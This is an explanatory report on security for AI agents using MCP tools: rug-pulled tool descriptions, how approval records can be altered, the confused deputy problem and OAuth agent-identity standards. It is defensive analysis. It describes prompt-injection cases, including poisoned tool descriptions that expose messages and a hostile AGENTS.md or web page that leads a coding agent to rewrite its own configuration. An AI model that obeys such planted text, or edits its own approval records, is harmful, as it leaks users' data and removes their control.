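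There is less public evidence of hostile changes to descriptions. Microsoft reports that the techniques in its invoice scenario appeared in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents". It doesn't name any victims, give the number of cases, or specify whether the attackers changed a description after approval or used a hostile one from the start.

The NSA's real-world examples include an attack on a WhatsApp server that researchers staged as a demonstration. They connected an agent to the WhatsApp server and to a malicious server, whose tool description led the agent to expose the user's messages. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction during installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use.

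Shen and colleagues list rug pulls as a separate category among 38 threats to MCP. They accept laboratory demonstrations as evidence for a category, so the inclusion of rug pulls doesn't show that attackers have used them. They rely on community reports for their evidence of poisoned descriptions in two public directories of MCP servers.

Other malicious packages have posed as MCP servers and acted without first gaining approval. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a fake MCP server for the Postgres database that, when installed, sent information about the user's computer to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) describes a similar package from July that also collected the user's configuration files. An attacker who wants only this kind of information doesn't need a rug pull.

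The small number of public cases is weak evidence that rug pulls are rare. A supplier can restore the original description after an attack, and a host that doesn't keep old definitions has no record of what the model received. Each action in the logs may also look normal, as in Microsoft's scenario.

### Objections to the argument

Many users would say that they trusted the publisher and not a particular version of the tool. On this view, consent covers future versions from the start. People accept this arrangement with web browsers, which update themselves. Few users want to approve every browser update, and asking them to would probably make them less safe by delaying security fixes.

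This is a good answer when the user knows the publisher and understands that the tool will change. But the approval then depends on the publisher being who the user thinks it is. Anyone who installed postmark-mcp because they trusted Postmark had given control of their email to somebody else.

The comparison with browsers is also weaker for remote servers. An update to a remote weather service ordinarily affects only what the service does with the data it receives, but a change to its tool description can affect what the agent does with the user's files and email. A user may trust a company to maintain a forecast without trusting it to give the agent instructions about their email. The comparison is closer for a local server, which may already be able to run any code on the user's computer, as a browser update could.

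Users often don't read the first description, especially when the host shows only a short summary, so a more cynical objection is that they lose nothing when it changes. But if a user never understood the original tool, their consent was already weak, and a later change doesn't improve it.

Users can also have good reasons for approving a tool without reading its description. A security team may have examined the tool, a colleague may have recommended it, or it may have worked well for months. These reasons all concern the tool as it was before the change. People who rely on them have little cause to check the tool again, and Bhatt and colleagues think users are unlikely to scrutinise a tool they believe they have already vetted.

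The objection does count against some remedies, such as asking for approval again. A person who ignored the first description will probably ignore the second, and may click through the new prompt without understanding any more than before. Renewed approval is useful only if somebody compares the two versions.

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same, which is the hardest problem for anyone designing a safeguard. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. The name and version number stay the same. The change in postmark-mcp was of the same kind, although its version number increased.

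These cases support the argument about consent, because the user agreed to a tool that behaved as described and the description has since become false. They also show that checking definitions is not enough. Comparing versions of the code is not enough either, because a tool's description can change while the server's code stays the same. A server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration can be written to present a new description after a certain number of uses.

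After approval, a host can check a local server's code and tool definitions for changes. With a remote server, it can only check the definitions and monitor the server's behaviour. Definitions deserve particular attention because they can affect how an agent uses every other tool.

### Which changes exceed the original approval

An approval can reasonably cover a change if the tool still does the same thing, with the same data, for the same party, and the new text doesn't alter how the model uses other tools. This can be difficult to judge, as the following cases show.

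The original approval clearly covers a corrected spelling mistake, but a host can't easily recognise one. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a text, shows only that the text has changed. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* points out that this comparison can't distinguish an honest maintainer's rewording from a rug pull. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since removing the single word "not" from a warning reverses its meaning. Someone has to compare the two texts, and honest maintainers change descriptions often enough to make this a regular task.

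A new optional parameter needs a new approval if it can carry a new kind of data or send data to a new place, even if every existing call still works. Adding a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit to a weather tool gives the server almost no new information about the user. DEV Community describes a riskier change, in which a file-reading tool that originally accepts only the file's location later also accepts a web address, to which it sends the file's contents. The agent fills in the new parameter because it follows the tool's description.

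A new tool on an approved server raises the question of what the user approved. According to tianpan.co, the client treats the tool list as a statement of the authority the user has granted, while the server treats it as a list of what is currently available. If a server approved for searching documents later offers a tool for deleting them, the original approval shouldn't cover the deletion tool. Asking before the first call would be too late to stop a poisoned description from reaching the model, so the host should keep the new definition out of the model's context until someone has approved the tool.

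A tool's new owner may leave its code and definitions unchanged. An approval based on a review of one version still makes sense while that version stays in place, but one based on trust in the old owner doesn't, because the new owner controls future updates. Ending such approvals when ownership changes is difficult because a client may have no way of knowing that the project was sold. The tool's definition has no field for its owner, and the server's stated identity is unverified.

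A server can also move to a new web address, or endpoint. If the same company moves it between its own data centres, the user's data still goes to the party the user approved. A move to another company's systems gives the data to a new recipient, even if every tool definition stays the same. An operator can also make such a move without changing the address, by directing its traffic to different machines, so watching for a new address won't catch every case. A host that identifies the server only by its display name could miss the move even when the address changes.

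## What the approval record is tied to and who can alter it

When a user approves a tool, the host usually stores the decision so it doesn't have to ask again. This approval record may be a line in a settings file, an entry in an administrator's list, or data kept in memory until the session ends. The next time the agent calls the tool, the host allows the call if it finds a matching record. An attacker can exploit this by changing the tool without changing the feature that the host checks, or by writing a false record.

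### What the host compares

The table shows five ways a host could recognise the weather server it approved earlier.

| Record is tied to | The host accepts the server if | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | It is still called "weather" | Everything else, including who runs it |
| Server address | It is still at the same web address | The code, the tool definitions and the machines behind the address |
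| Package version | It still has version number 1.4.2 | Anything the server downloads while running, or code that the supplier replaces without a new number |
| Launch command | The same command still starts it | The program that the command fetches or opens |
| Hash of the full content | The content has the same fingerprint | Anything the host did not include in the hash, such as code on a remote machine |

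A server's name is the weakest thing to tie an approval to. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that a name on a list of allowed servers "is not a security control", because a user can call any server `github`. For the same reason, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes matching by name in its Copilot coding assistant as a convenience.

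An address is more useful for a remote server because it limits where the user's data goes first. Administrators often weaken this limit with wildcards. If a company allows every address under `example.com`, it also allows any server anyone sets up there later.

For a local server, Claude Code can compare the launch command exactly, including every argument and its order. It doesn't compare the command's environment variables, although Anthropic notes that some of them change what the program loads at startup. The gap is bigger when the command fetches the newest version of a package. A user who had approved such a command for postmark-mcp would have received the hostile version 1.0.16 with no change to the command. Including the version number in the command would have prevented this, but it would not help if a supplier changed what an existing version does, as in Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper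 example.

A hash detects any change to the material it covers, however small. The host's developers have to decide what to hash, because a matching hash of the configuration entry doesn't show whether the tool definitions or the code have changed.

### The Cursor flaw

Cursor, the code editor in the Invariant Labs experiments, tied its approvals to names until July 2025. Writing for the security company Check Point, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) described the consequences in *CVE-2025-54136*. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

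Cursor can read its list of MCP servers from a file in the project folder. Developers who share a project through a common repository therefore share this list too. Each entry has a name and a command that starts a server on the developer's own computer. Cursor asked for approval when an entry first appeared, and an attacker could exploit the stored answer as follows:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command to the shared project.
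2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that gives them control of the colleague's computer.
4. The colleague receives the updated project. Cursor recognises the name and runs the new command without asking, then runs it again every time the project opens.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needed either write access to a branch the victim was using that contained a server the victim had already approved, or some way to write files on the victim's machine. The Hacker News reported a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is rated high. The attack didn't involve misleading a model, so a model that refused every poisoned description would not have stopped it.

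Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. The user must accept or reject the modified entry before it takes effect. Because every change requires approval, Cursor doesn't have to judge which changes are dangerous.

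The fix protects only the configuration entry, so an approved command that fetches the newest version of a package can still download a malicious release without an approval prompt.

### Approvals tied to a folder

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a similar problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents ask whether the user trusts a project folder, then tie the answer to the folder's location. Mindgard found that if somebody later changed a server's command in that folder, the agent would run the new command the next time it started, without asking again. Mindgard reported the problem to the agents' developers in February 2026.

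A folder approval covers servers, instruction files and hooks, which are commands the agent runs automatically at set moments. In Codex, a project's configuration can also influence the sandbox and the approval policy, so an approved folder can contain settings that weaken later approvals.

All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that trusting a project includes trusting its future contents, and that developers should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI made a similar point and added that repeated prompts could tire users. Google said the behaviour was intended.

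The companies' argument is partly reasonable, because somebody who can change a project's agent configuration can usually also change its tests or build scripts, which the developer is likely to run soon anyway. But a changed server command runs as soon as the agent starts, before the developer has chosen to run anything. Mindgard also points out that reviewers can easily miss one altered word in a forty-file change, and that somebody who joins a project in July benefits from trust the user gave in January.

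Checking project configurations for changes need not be burdensome, because they often stay the same for months. According to Mindgard, Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel old approvals.

Mindgard endorses VS Code's renewed prompt after a configuration change, but according to VS Code's current security guidance, servers configured in a project can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project. A user who wants to check each server's command has to do so before trusting the project.

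### Who can write the record

Tying an approval record to the right content doesn't help if an attacker can create a new record. If approvals are kept in a shared repository, anyone with write access can add or change them, and so can anyone who steals one of those accounts. The approvals can therefore be trusted only if every contributor is careful.

In Claude Code, a project's settings file can approve the project's own servers, but Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores these approvals until the user trusts the folder. The protection therefore depends on the user's answer to the trust dialog. Automated runs are more exposed because, with nobody to answer a prompt, Claude Code loads the project's servers without asking unless a setting excludes them.

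Settings outside the repository can also be vulnerable. Coding agents and local servers usually run under the user's own account on the computer. Unless something else restricts them, either could write to the user's settings files and add an approval.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes a hostile file called `AGENTS.md` that the company found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for a file with this name when they start and treat its contents as instructions for the project. An attacker wrote this one to make the agent rewrite its own configuration, which would let the attacker install malware or get the user's login token. When the agent tried to install a known malicious package, Forever's software stopped it before any code ran.

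Nobody knows how the `AGENTS.md` file got into the Downloads folder. A website can save a file there without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Forever reproduced the attack on Codex with the attacker's original file, and also on Claude Code. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, Claude Code had only started in September to read `AGENTS.md` files in folders without their own `CLAUDE.md`.

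Forever reports that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The figure counts customers, not users, so a large company may be included because of one employee. Forever also sells monitoring for agents, as Cornelißen notes, so it benefits if the problem looks common. The attack on the customer's machine is evidence that attackers are trying this method, but the percentage is weaker evidence of how many people are at risk.

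Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. This is a persuasive defense of letting the agent read the file, but a much less persuasive one of letting it change its own configuration. A host can block those changes and still let the agent follow project instructions.

Attackers and researchers seem to be paying attention to this weakness. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in AWS's coding agent Kiro, which rewrote its own list of MCP servers after reading hidden instructions on a web page. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) reports a new class of worm that hides in agents' configuration files and spreads through an organisation's repositories.

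According to Anthropic, a saved permission to edit files does not pre-approve changes to Claude Code's settings folder, its list of project servers or several other sensitive files. The user decides on these changes in Manual mode, and a second model reviews them in auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions.

The user can undo much of this protection by answering one prompt. The prompt for editing a project's settings folder can include an option to allow further edits there for the rest of the session. Choosing it lets the agent edit some of the records that limit it. A mode that bypasses permission checks removes the protection entirely, though administrators can disable that mode.

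Claude Code also has a setting that stops its file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode. But an agent that can run programs may be able to change those files without the editing tools. Anthropic warns that its rules for reading and editing files don't cover a script that opens the files itself, and recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system. An approval record is safest where the operating system denies write access to both the agent and its local servers.

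### How far an approval reaches and how long it lasts

An approval that covers one call can do limited damage if the tool later changes. The same approval becomes more dangerous when the host applies it to other projects or keeps it indefinitely. Claude Code has examples of each scope:

| Scope | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The user answers "Yes" to a request | After that call |
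| Session | The user allows further file edits | When the session closes |
| Project | The user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command | When somebody removes the rule |
| User | The user accepts the warning about bypassing permissions | When somebody removes the setting |
| Organisation | An administrator allows a server | When an administrator changes the list |

Anthropic says that Claude Code normally saves the table's project approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the top of the repository, and applies it in every subfolder and in additional working copies of the repository. The file is meant for one developer's settings, so colleagues don't automatically share the approval.

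For MCP tools, an "always allow" rule in Claude Code contains the server's name and the tool's name, as in `mcp__weather__get_forecast`. The rule would still match after the supplier rewrote the tool's description, and it would match a different server that the user later added under the same name. A rule can also end in a wildcard, as in `mcp__weather__*`, which covers every tool on the server, including any the supplier adds later.

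Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that limits an MCP tool to particular arguments. A user who is happy to send "Leeds" to the weather server must therefore approve the tool for every town or keep answering each request.

Expiry would limit the harm from approvals that people have forgotten. If the weather approval lasted thirty days, a supplier who turned hostile after a year could not use it unless the user had renewed it. Expiry would not stop a hostile change on the second day, and a short approval period would interrupt people who use a tool constantly. Expiry makes most sense for tools that people use rarely or that can reach sensitive data.

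A user can also withdraw an approval early, but the host may leave part of the access in place. Anthropic explains that when a user removes a remote server, Claude Code deletes the OAuth tokens it stored for that server but doesn't revoke them at the authorization server. Anyone who has copied a token could keep using it until it expires or is revoked. To revoke the tokens, the user has to log out of the server before removing it, and this works only if the authorization server supports revocation.

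An agent that is already running can also keep using a server after an administrator removes it. Anthropic says that when the server was provided through managed settings, an interactive session disconnects after reading the new settings, but an automated run keeps the server until the run ends. A company that discovers a hostile server therefore has to stop these automated runs as well as remove the server from the settings.

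### What administrators can lock

By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect any MCP server. An administrator can restrict this by placing a file called `managed-mcp.json` in a protected system folder. Claude Code then loads only the servers in that file, apart from a few exceptions that administrators control. Writing to the folder requires administrator rights, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't add a server to the file.

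A less restrictive option is an allowlist, which lets users choose among approved servers but is easy to misconfigure. Claude Code normally combines the company's list with each user's own, so a user, or an agent that can edit the user's settings, can add servers to the combined list. Anthropic provides a separate setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, to prevent this. A similarly named setting locks the permissions for individual tools but not the list of servers.

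If the allowlist contains at least one server address, every remote server must match an allowed address, so a user can't get a different server accepted by giving it an approved name. The same applies to launch commands for local servers. Users can always block more servers for themselves, which is safe because it only reduces what the agent can use.

GitHub Copilot's controls have changed quickly. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a November 2025 version that checked remote servers by name and address but local servers only by name. A developer could therefore edit the local configuration to run a different program under an approved name. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to approve only remote servers.

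By August 2026, GitHub had added exact matching of local commands and their arguments. Copilot also blocks a server if it can't verify the configuration. If several policies apply, the server must satisfy all of them. The rules work in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code gives centrally managed settings installed by device-management software priority over those delivered from a server.

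Companies can keep Copilot's allowlist in a private repository on GitHub. Anyone who can change that repository's main branch can approve a server for the whole enterprise. The allowlist therefore needs much tighter access controls than ordinary project code, and no coding agent should have permission to change it.

Both companies' allowlists identify servers by address, command or name and don't compare tool definitions, so a supplier can rewrite a tool description on an allowed server and the server will stay on the list.

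### Requirements for a sound record

An approval record should be tied to everything the reviewer relied on that the host can check. For a local server, this includes the launch command, the program's version and contents, and the tool definitions. Mindgard proposes storing hashes of the configuration files and any files they refer to, then checking the files against them at the start of each session. If something has changed, the host would show the old and new text and refuse to start the changed part without approval. The host would have to keep a copy of the old text, since it can't be recovered from a hash.

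The agent and its servers must not be able to write to the approval record. On a company computer, a file controlled by an administrator can meet this requirement. On a personal computer, the host could keep approvals under a separate system account, or run the agent in a sandbox that has no access to them. Asking the model not to edit the record is not enough, because a misled model may edit it anyway.

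Each approval record should have an end date and a stated scope, so that approval for one project does not accidentally apply to others. Withdrawing an approval should also stop active sessions and revoke any tokens that came with it.

The host should log who approved what, when, and for which projects, along with every later change. Claude Code can export the names of the servers and tools that people use if an administrator enables it, but a log of use doesn't show what someone agreed to. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, investigators would need the tool description from the day of the approval and the one the model received before it sent the invoices. The host should send the log to a separate system, because an attacker who can rewrite an approval on the user's computer can probably rewrite a log stored beside it.

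## How an agent acts with its user's permissions

The host uses an approval record to determine whether it may run a tool. The service that receives the request, such as a mail provider, decides separately whether to carry it out, usually based on the account behind the request. An agent misled by hostile text still uses the right account, so its request passes this check. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which programmers described long before AI agents existed.

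### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a shared compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory that held the statistics.

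The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output destroyed the billing records.

The operating system correctly determined that the compiler could write to that file, but it didn't check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, attributes this to too much "ambient authority", meaning permissions that a program always has, regardless of what it is doing or for whom.

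Hardy considered several obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

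Hardy points out that the code for writing the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. An agent's tool can become dangerous in the same way, without any change to the code or description the user approved, if the user connects a new account that gives a misled agent much more to misuse.

Tymshare's first fix let the compiler choose which authority to use for each file, its own or the customer's. The attempt to write to the billing file would have failed under the customer's authority. But the fix became complicated because some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file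 would have no capability for that file to give. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system on this principle.

### The agent as deputy

Suppose Maria has an agent that can read and send email from her account. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the host sends the mail service a request with Maria's access token. The service confirms that the token is valid and permits sending, then sends the contract. The attacker doesn't need access to Maria's mailbox. A poisoned tool description can have the same result, as it did in Invariant Labs' experiment with the email tool.

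Maria's agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had two authorities, and its programmers knew which code served which purpose, so they could make the debugging code always use the customer's authority. The agent has only Maria's authority, but it reads text from many people. Her request and the attacker's are in the same context, and the host's code doesn't mark which planned actions are hers. Tymshare's first fix would work here only if the model could reliably trace each action to the text that prompted it.

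Capabilities would help when Maria can choose the object in advance. If she selects one contract and asks for a summary, the host can give the agent access to that file alone. A hostile instruction to open another file then fails, because knowing the file's name doesn't give the agent access to it. Capabilities would help much less if she asks the agent to handle her inbox. That task requires permission to read any message and reply to many people, and an attacker can exploit permission that broad.

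### A proxy with one identity for many clients

MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw, in which the deputy is a server and the attack doesn't require misleading a model. An MCP proxy server connects many clients to an outside service, such as an online file store. The proxy uses the same identity with the file store for every client. After Maria first consents, the file store may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen the next time the proxy requests access.

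Maria agreed to let one application reach her files, but the design treats her consent to the proxy as covering every client that uses it. If the proxy also lets unknown clients register themselves, a hostile client can use her earlier consent, and she may never see a screen that mentions that client.

The Model Context Protocol requires these proxies to get the user's consent for each client before sending the user to the outside service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show the address that will receive the result of the sign-in. The address matters because a hostile client can use a familiar name. If the proxy stores the user's consent in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to that client.

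The July 2026 revision discourages the automatic registration that makes this attack possible, but keeps it for older systems. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack still applies to some proxies. A user can't easily tell whether a proxy asks for consent correctly, so this flaw is mainly for server developers to fix.

### Tokens that reach the wrong service

A different flaw, token passthrough, occurs when a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards that token to another service. Suppose a scheduling server receives a token for Maria's calendar provider and passes it on unchanged. The provider may assume that the token came from the program it was meant for, or that the scheduling server has already checked it. If both assumptions are false, someone with a stolen calendar token can reach Maria's data through the scheduling server.

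Passthrough also weakens safeguards that depend on knowing which program is calling, such as the request limits and traffic monitoring cited in the Model Context Protocol documentation. The provider's logs may attribute the scheduling server's requests to a different program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids passthrough and requires audience binding, which ties each token to the service meant to accept it. The client must name the server's address in a `resource` parameter both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The server must reject any token meant for another service. If the scheduling server needs Maria's calendar, it must get a separate token from the calendar provider's authorization server.

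This protection depends partly on the authorization server, which MCP doesn't control. Clients must send the `resource` parameter to every authorization server, but one that doesn't support it won't bind the token to an audience. The authorization rules also cover only MCP servers that clients reach over HTTP, not local ones.

Software can prevent both server flaws because it can look up which client Maria approved and which service a token is for. However, the mail service in the earlier example has no record of who wanted the contract sent.

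### Four ways for an agent to hold authority

Companies and users can give an agent authority in several ways. The choice affects how much damage a misled agent can do and what investigators can find out afterwards.

| Arrangement | What a misled agent can reach | Who appears in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Everything the user can do in the service | The user |
| A shared service account | Everything the account can do, often for many users | The service account |
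| A token that names user and agent | Whatever the token's scopes allow | Both |
| A separate agent identity | Whatever an administrator granted the agent | The agent |

An agent uses the user's session when it works in a browser where the user has already signed in. This is easy to set up but leaves the poorest record of who acted. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) explains that the log shows the user's name whether the request came from an agent, a script or someone who stole the session. WorkOS sells sign-in software, so it has an interest in the problem, but its point about the log is correct. An employee whose agent leaked a document would have trouble showing that they hadn't sent it themselves.

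An agent using a shared service account is closest to Hardy's compiler because it has authority that the person asking may lack. Suppose an intern can't open the payroll file but can ask questions of an agent whose account can. The intern may learn people's salaries without any hostile text. The payroll system's log shows only the service account, so the company needs the agent's own records to find out who asked.

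A token that names both parties gives investigators more to work with. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to do this with existing OAuth standards. Their paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In their scheme, the main contents of a token for Maria's agent might look like this:

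```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "client_id": "inbox-agent",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "mail:read mail:send"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, `client_id` the agent and `aud` the audience. The IETF draft requires the service to use these identifiers when deciding whether to allow a request. A mail service could therefore let Maria delete her whole archive but refuse the same request from her agent. The company can also revoke the agent's access without affecting Maria's.

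Naming the agent doesn't by itself limit the harm it can do if it is misled. If the token carries all of Maria's permissions and the service has no special rules for agents, a misled agent can do as much harm as it could in her own session.

A separate agent identity makes sense for work that runs without a user present, such as a nightly stock report. The administrator can give this agent fewer permissions than any employee has. If the agent later answers questions from the whole company, it has the payroll problem too, because people can use it to reach data they can't open themselves. Its log entries also need a field for the person who asked.

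A token that names both the user and the agent is the best of these arrangements for an agent that works for one person at a time, if the token's scopes are narrow. It limits the agent to the user's own access and leaves a usable record.

### Standards work in 2026

The token above needs no new technology, but an ordinary OAuth consent screen usually names an application. If Maria runs several agents inside one application, her consent doesn't distinguish between them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an IETF draft, proposes adding a `requested_actor` parameter, which identifies the agent when the application asks for the user's consent. It also adds an `actor_token`, which the agent uses to prove its identity when the application collects the access token.

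That draft expired on February 26, 2026. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody submits a new version, so the expiry doesn't mean the proposal was rejected. In late April, a WorkOS article still presented the proposal as new, and a developer who relied on it could have built on an expired draft.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further, as an IETF working group has adopted it. The IETF's record from September 2026 shows that a working-group version has replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but it doesn't make the text a standard. The draft's six authors work for companies that include Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the identity company Okta.

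Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, and its credentials should expire quickly. They call fixed access keys an "antipattern" for agents because the keys work for anyone who copies them, don't show who is using them and are difficult to replace. They also rule out giving the model access to any credentials, so that hostile text can't make it reveal them.

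The IETF draft sets a stricter rule for confirmation than most hosts currently follow. Under the draft, a click on "Allow" in the host doesn't count as authorization on its own. The agent has to turn the user's answer into a grant from the authorization server, for example through a request that appears on the user's phone. A misled agent that can edit the host's settings could give itself a local approval, but it couldn't answer the request on the phone. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for such requests is a poor fit when an agent needs confirmation mid-task.

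Several other IETF drafts cover the same topic. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to preserve evidence of the user's consent and to handle delegation through a chain of parties. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) describes tokens that work for only one service and one sender, and whose authority can be reduced as the agent passes work on. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and neither of these is a working-group document.

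The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply identity standards to agents. The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how a company can limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November.

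Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that was declared stable in June 2026, is already in products. It moves access decisions from individual employees to the company's identity provider, the system they use to sign in to their work accounts. When an employee signs in, the provider issues a short-lived signed statement. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes its content as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The client exchanges the statement for an access token, and the employee sees no consent screen for the individual server.

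Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and VS Code support it too, as do servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other companies. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the format of the signed statement is still an IETF draft.

The extension lets a company prevent employees from connecting personal accounts to work tools, and lets it review access decisions for all servers in one place. It also spares employees a series of consent screens that many would accept without reading.

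The disadvantage is that an agent may have access to more services from the start. Under ordinary OAuth, Maria might have connected only her email and calendar. Now every server the administrator has enabled for her connects when she first signs in. Her access depends on her existing groups and roles, which the company probably designed for people. A role that is safe for Maria may be too broad for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

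### How common the server flaws are

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) identified 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, obtained source code for 14,353 of them, and searched it with a pattern-matching scanner. Two of the scanner's categories concern delegated authority: token passthrough, and servers that request or hold broader permissions than they need.

Kraishan also checked 42 alerts in each category by hand. Multiplying the scanner's figure by the share of alerts that proved correct (its precision) gives a corrected estimate.

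| Flaw | Servers flagged | Share of scanned servers | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Over-broad authority | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |

After the correction, over-broad authority is less than half as common as passthrough, although it appears more common beforehand. The scanner recognises passthrough fairly well because the code has a distinctive form, in which the caller's credential goes straight into an outgoing request. Whether a broad permission is a real problem depends on what happens when the server runs, which the scanner can't observe.

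After correction, about 77 servers had token passthrough and about 30 had over-broad authority. No server had alerts for both. Before correction, 2.09% of remotely hosted servers and 1.25% of locally installed ones had alerts for one or the other. Passthrough is also more serious on a remote server, because the user's credential ends up on a machine that somebody else controls.

The true rate of passthrough could be much higher. Kraishan also inspected 120 files where the scanner had found nothing, and two contained real flaws, both token passthrough. If those files were representative of the nearly 250,000 that the scanner searched, it would have missed far more cases than it found. Two cases are too few to estimate the true rate, so 0.54% is best treated as a minimum. One person did all the checking, and the census leaves out the third of registered servers whose code Kraishan couldn't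 obtain.

A census of server code also can't measure how often attackers mislead agents. The mail server in Maria's case would still send the contract even if its code had no flaws.

### Whether better authentication solves the problem

Much of the standards work aims, with good reason, to authenticate agents better, so that a server can reliably tell which agent is making a request and for whom. Kraishan's most common finding by far was servers open to the network without adequate protection, at 9.57% of those scanned, or 6.83% after correction. Some had authentication switched off, and others accepted connections from any network or requests from any website. Requiring a valid token would keep strangers from using many of these servers directly. Making tokens short-lived and audience-bound also limits what a thief can do with them.

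But none of this would have protected Maria's contract, because a manipulated agent still authenticates correctly. Suppose she signs in with the strongest method available, and her agent has its own verified identity. Its token is a few minutes old, names them both, and works only for this mail server and only from this host. The server would verify all of this and still send the contract to the attacker. Likewise, in Microsoft's invoice scenario, the agent queried the database with the analyst's genuine permissions.

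Keeping credentials away from the model doesn't prevent this either. It stops the model from revealing Maria's token, but a misled model can still request a call to the email tool, and the host attaches the token.

Transaction tokens have a similar limit. In the IETF draft, each token is tied to the details of one operation, such as the amount of a payment, so a thief can't reuse it for a larger payment. But if hostile text has already led the agent to request the wrong amount, the token will be tied to that amount.

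A better argument for agent identity is that it lets a service apply different rules to an agent than to its user. A mail service that can tell Maria from her agent could let the agent write drafts but ask her before it sends anything to a new address. That rule could have stopped the contract from being sent, if Maria had looked at the address. Authentication makes the rule possible, but somebody still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do for a given task. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to work out which permissions a task requires before it asks for them, but they leave the method outside the scope of their draft. If the agent has already read hostile text by then, it may ask for the permissions the attacker wants.

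Booth and colleagues list prompt injection separately from authentication and authorization. They ask both how to prevent it and how to limit the damage once it has happened. Listing it separately makes sense because a company that has finished its work on agent identity still has to answer both questions.

Better identity improves the evidence after an attack. The IETF draft requires each log entry to include at least the agent, the user, the tool, the action, the decision and the time. With such a log, Maria could show that her agent had sent the contract. The required fields don't include the text that prompted the action, so the log might not lead investigators to the hostile email.

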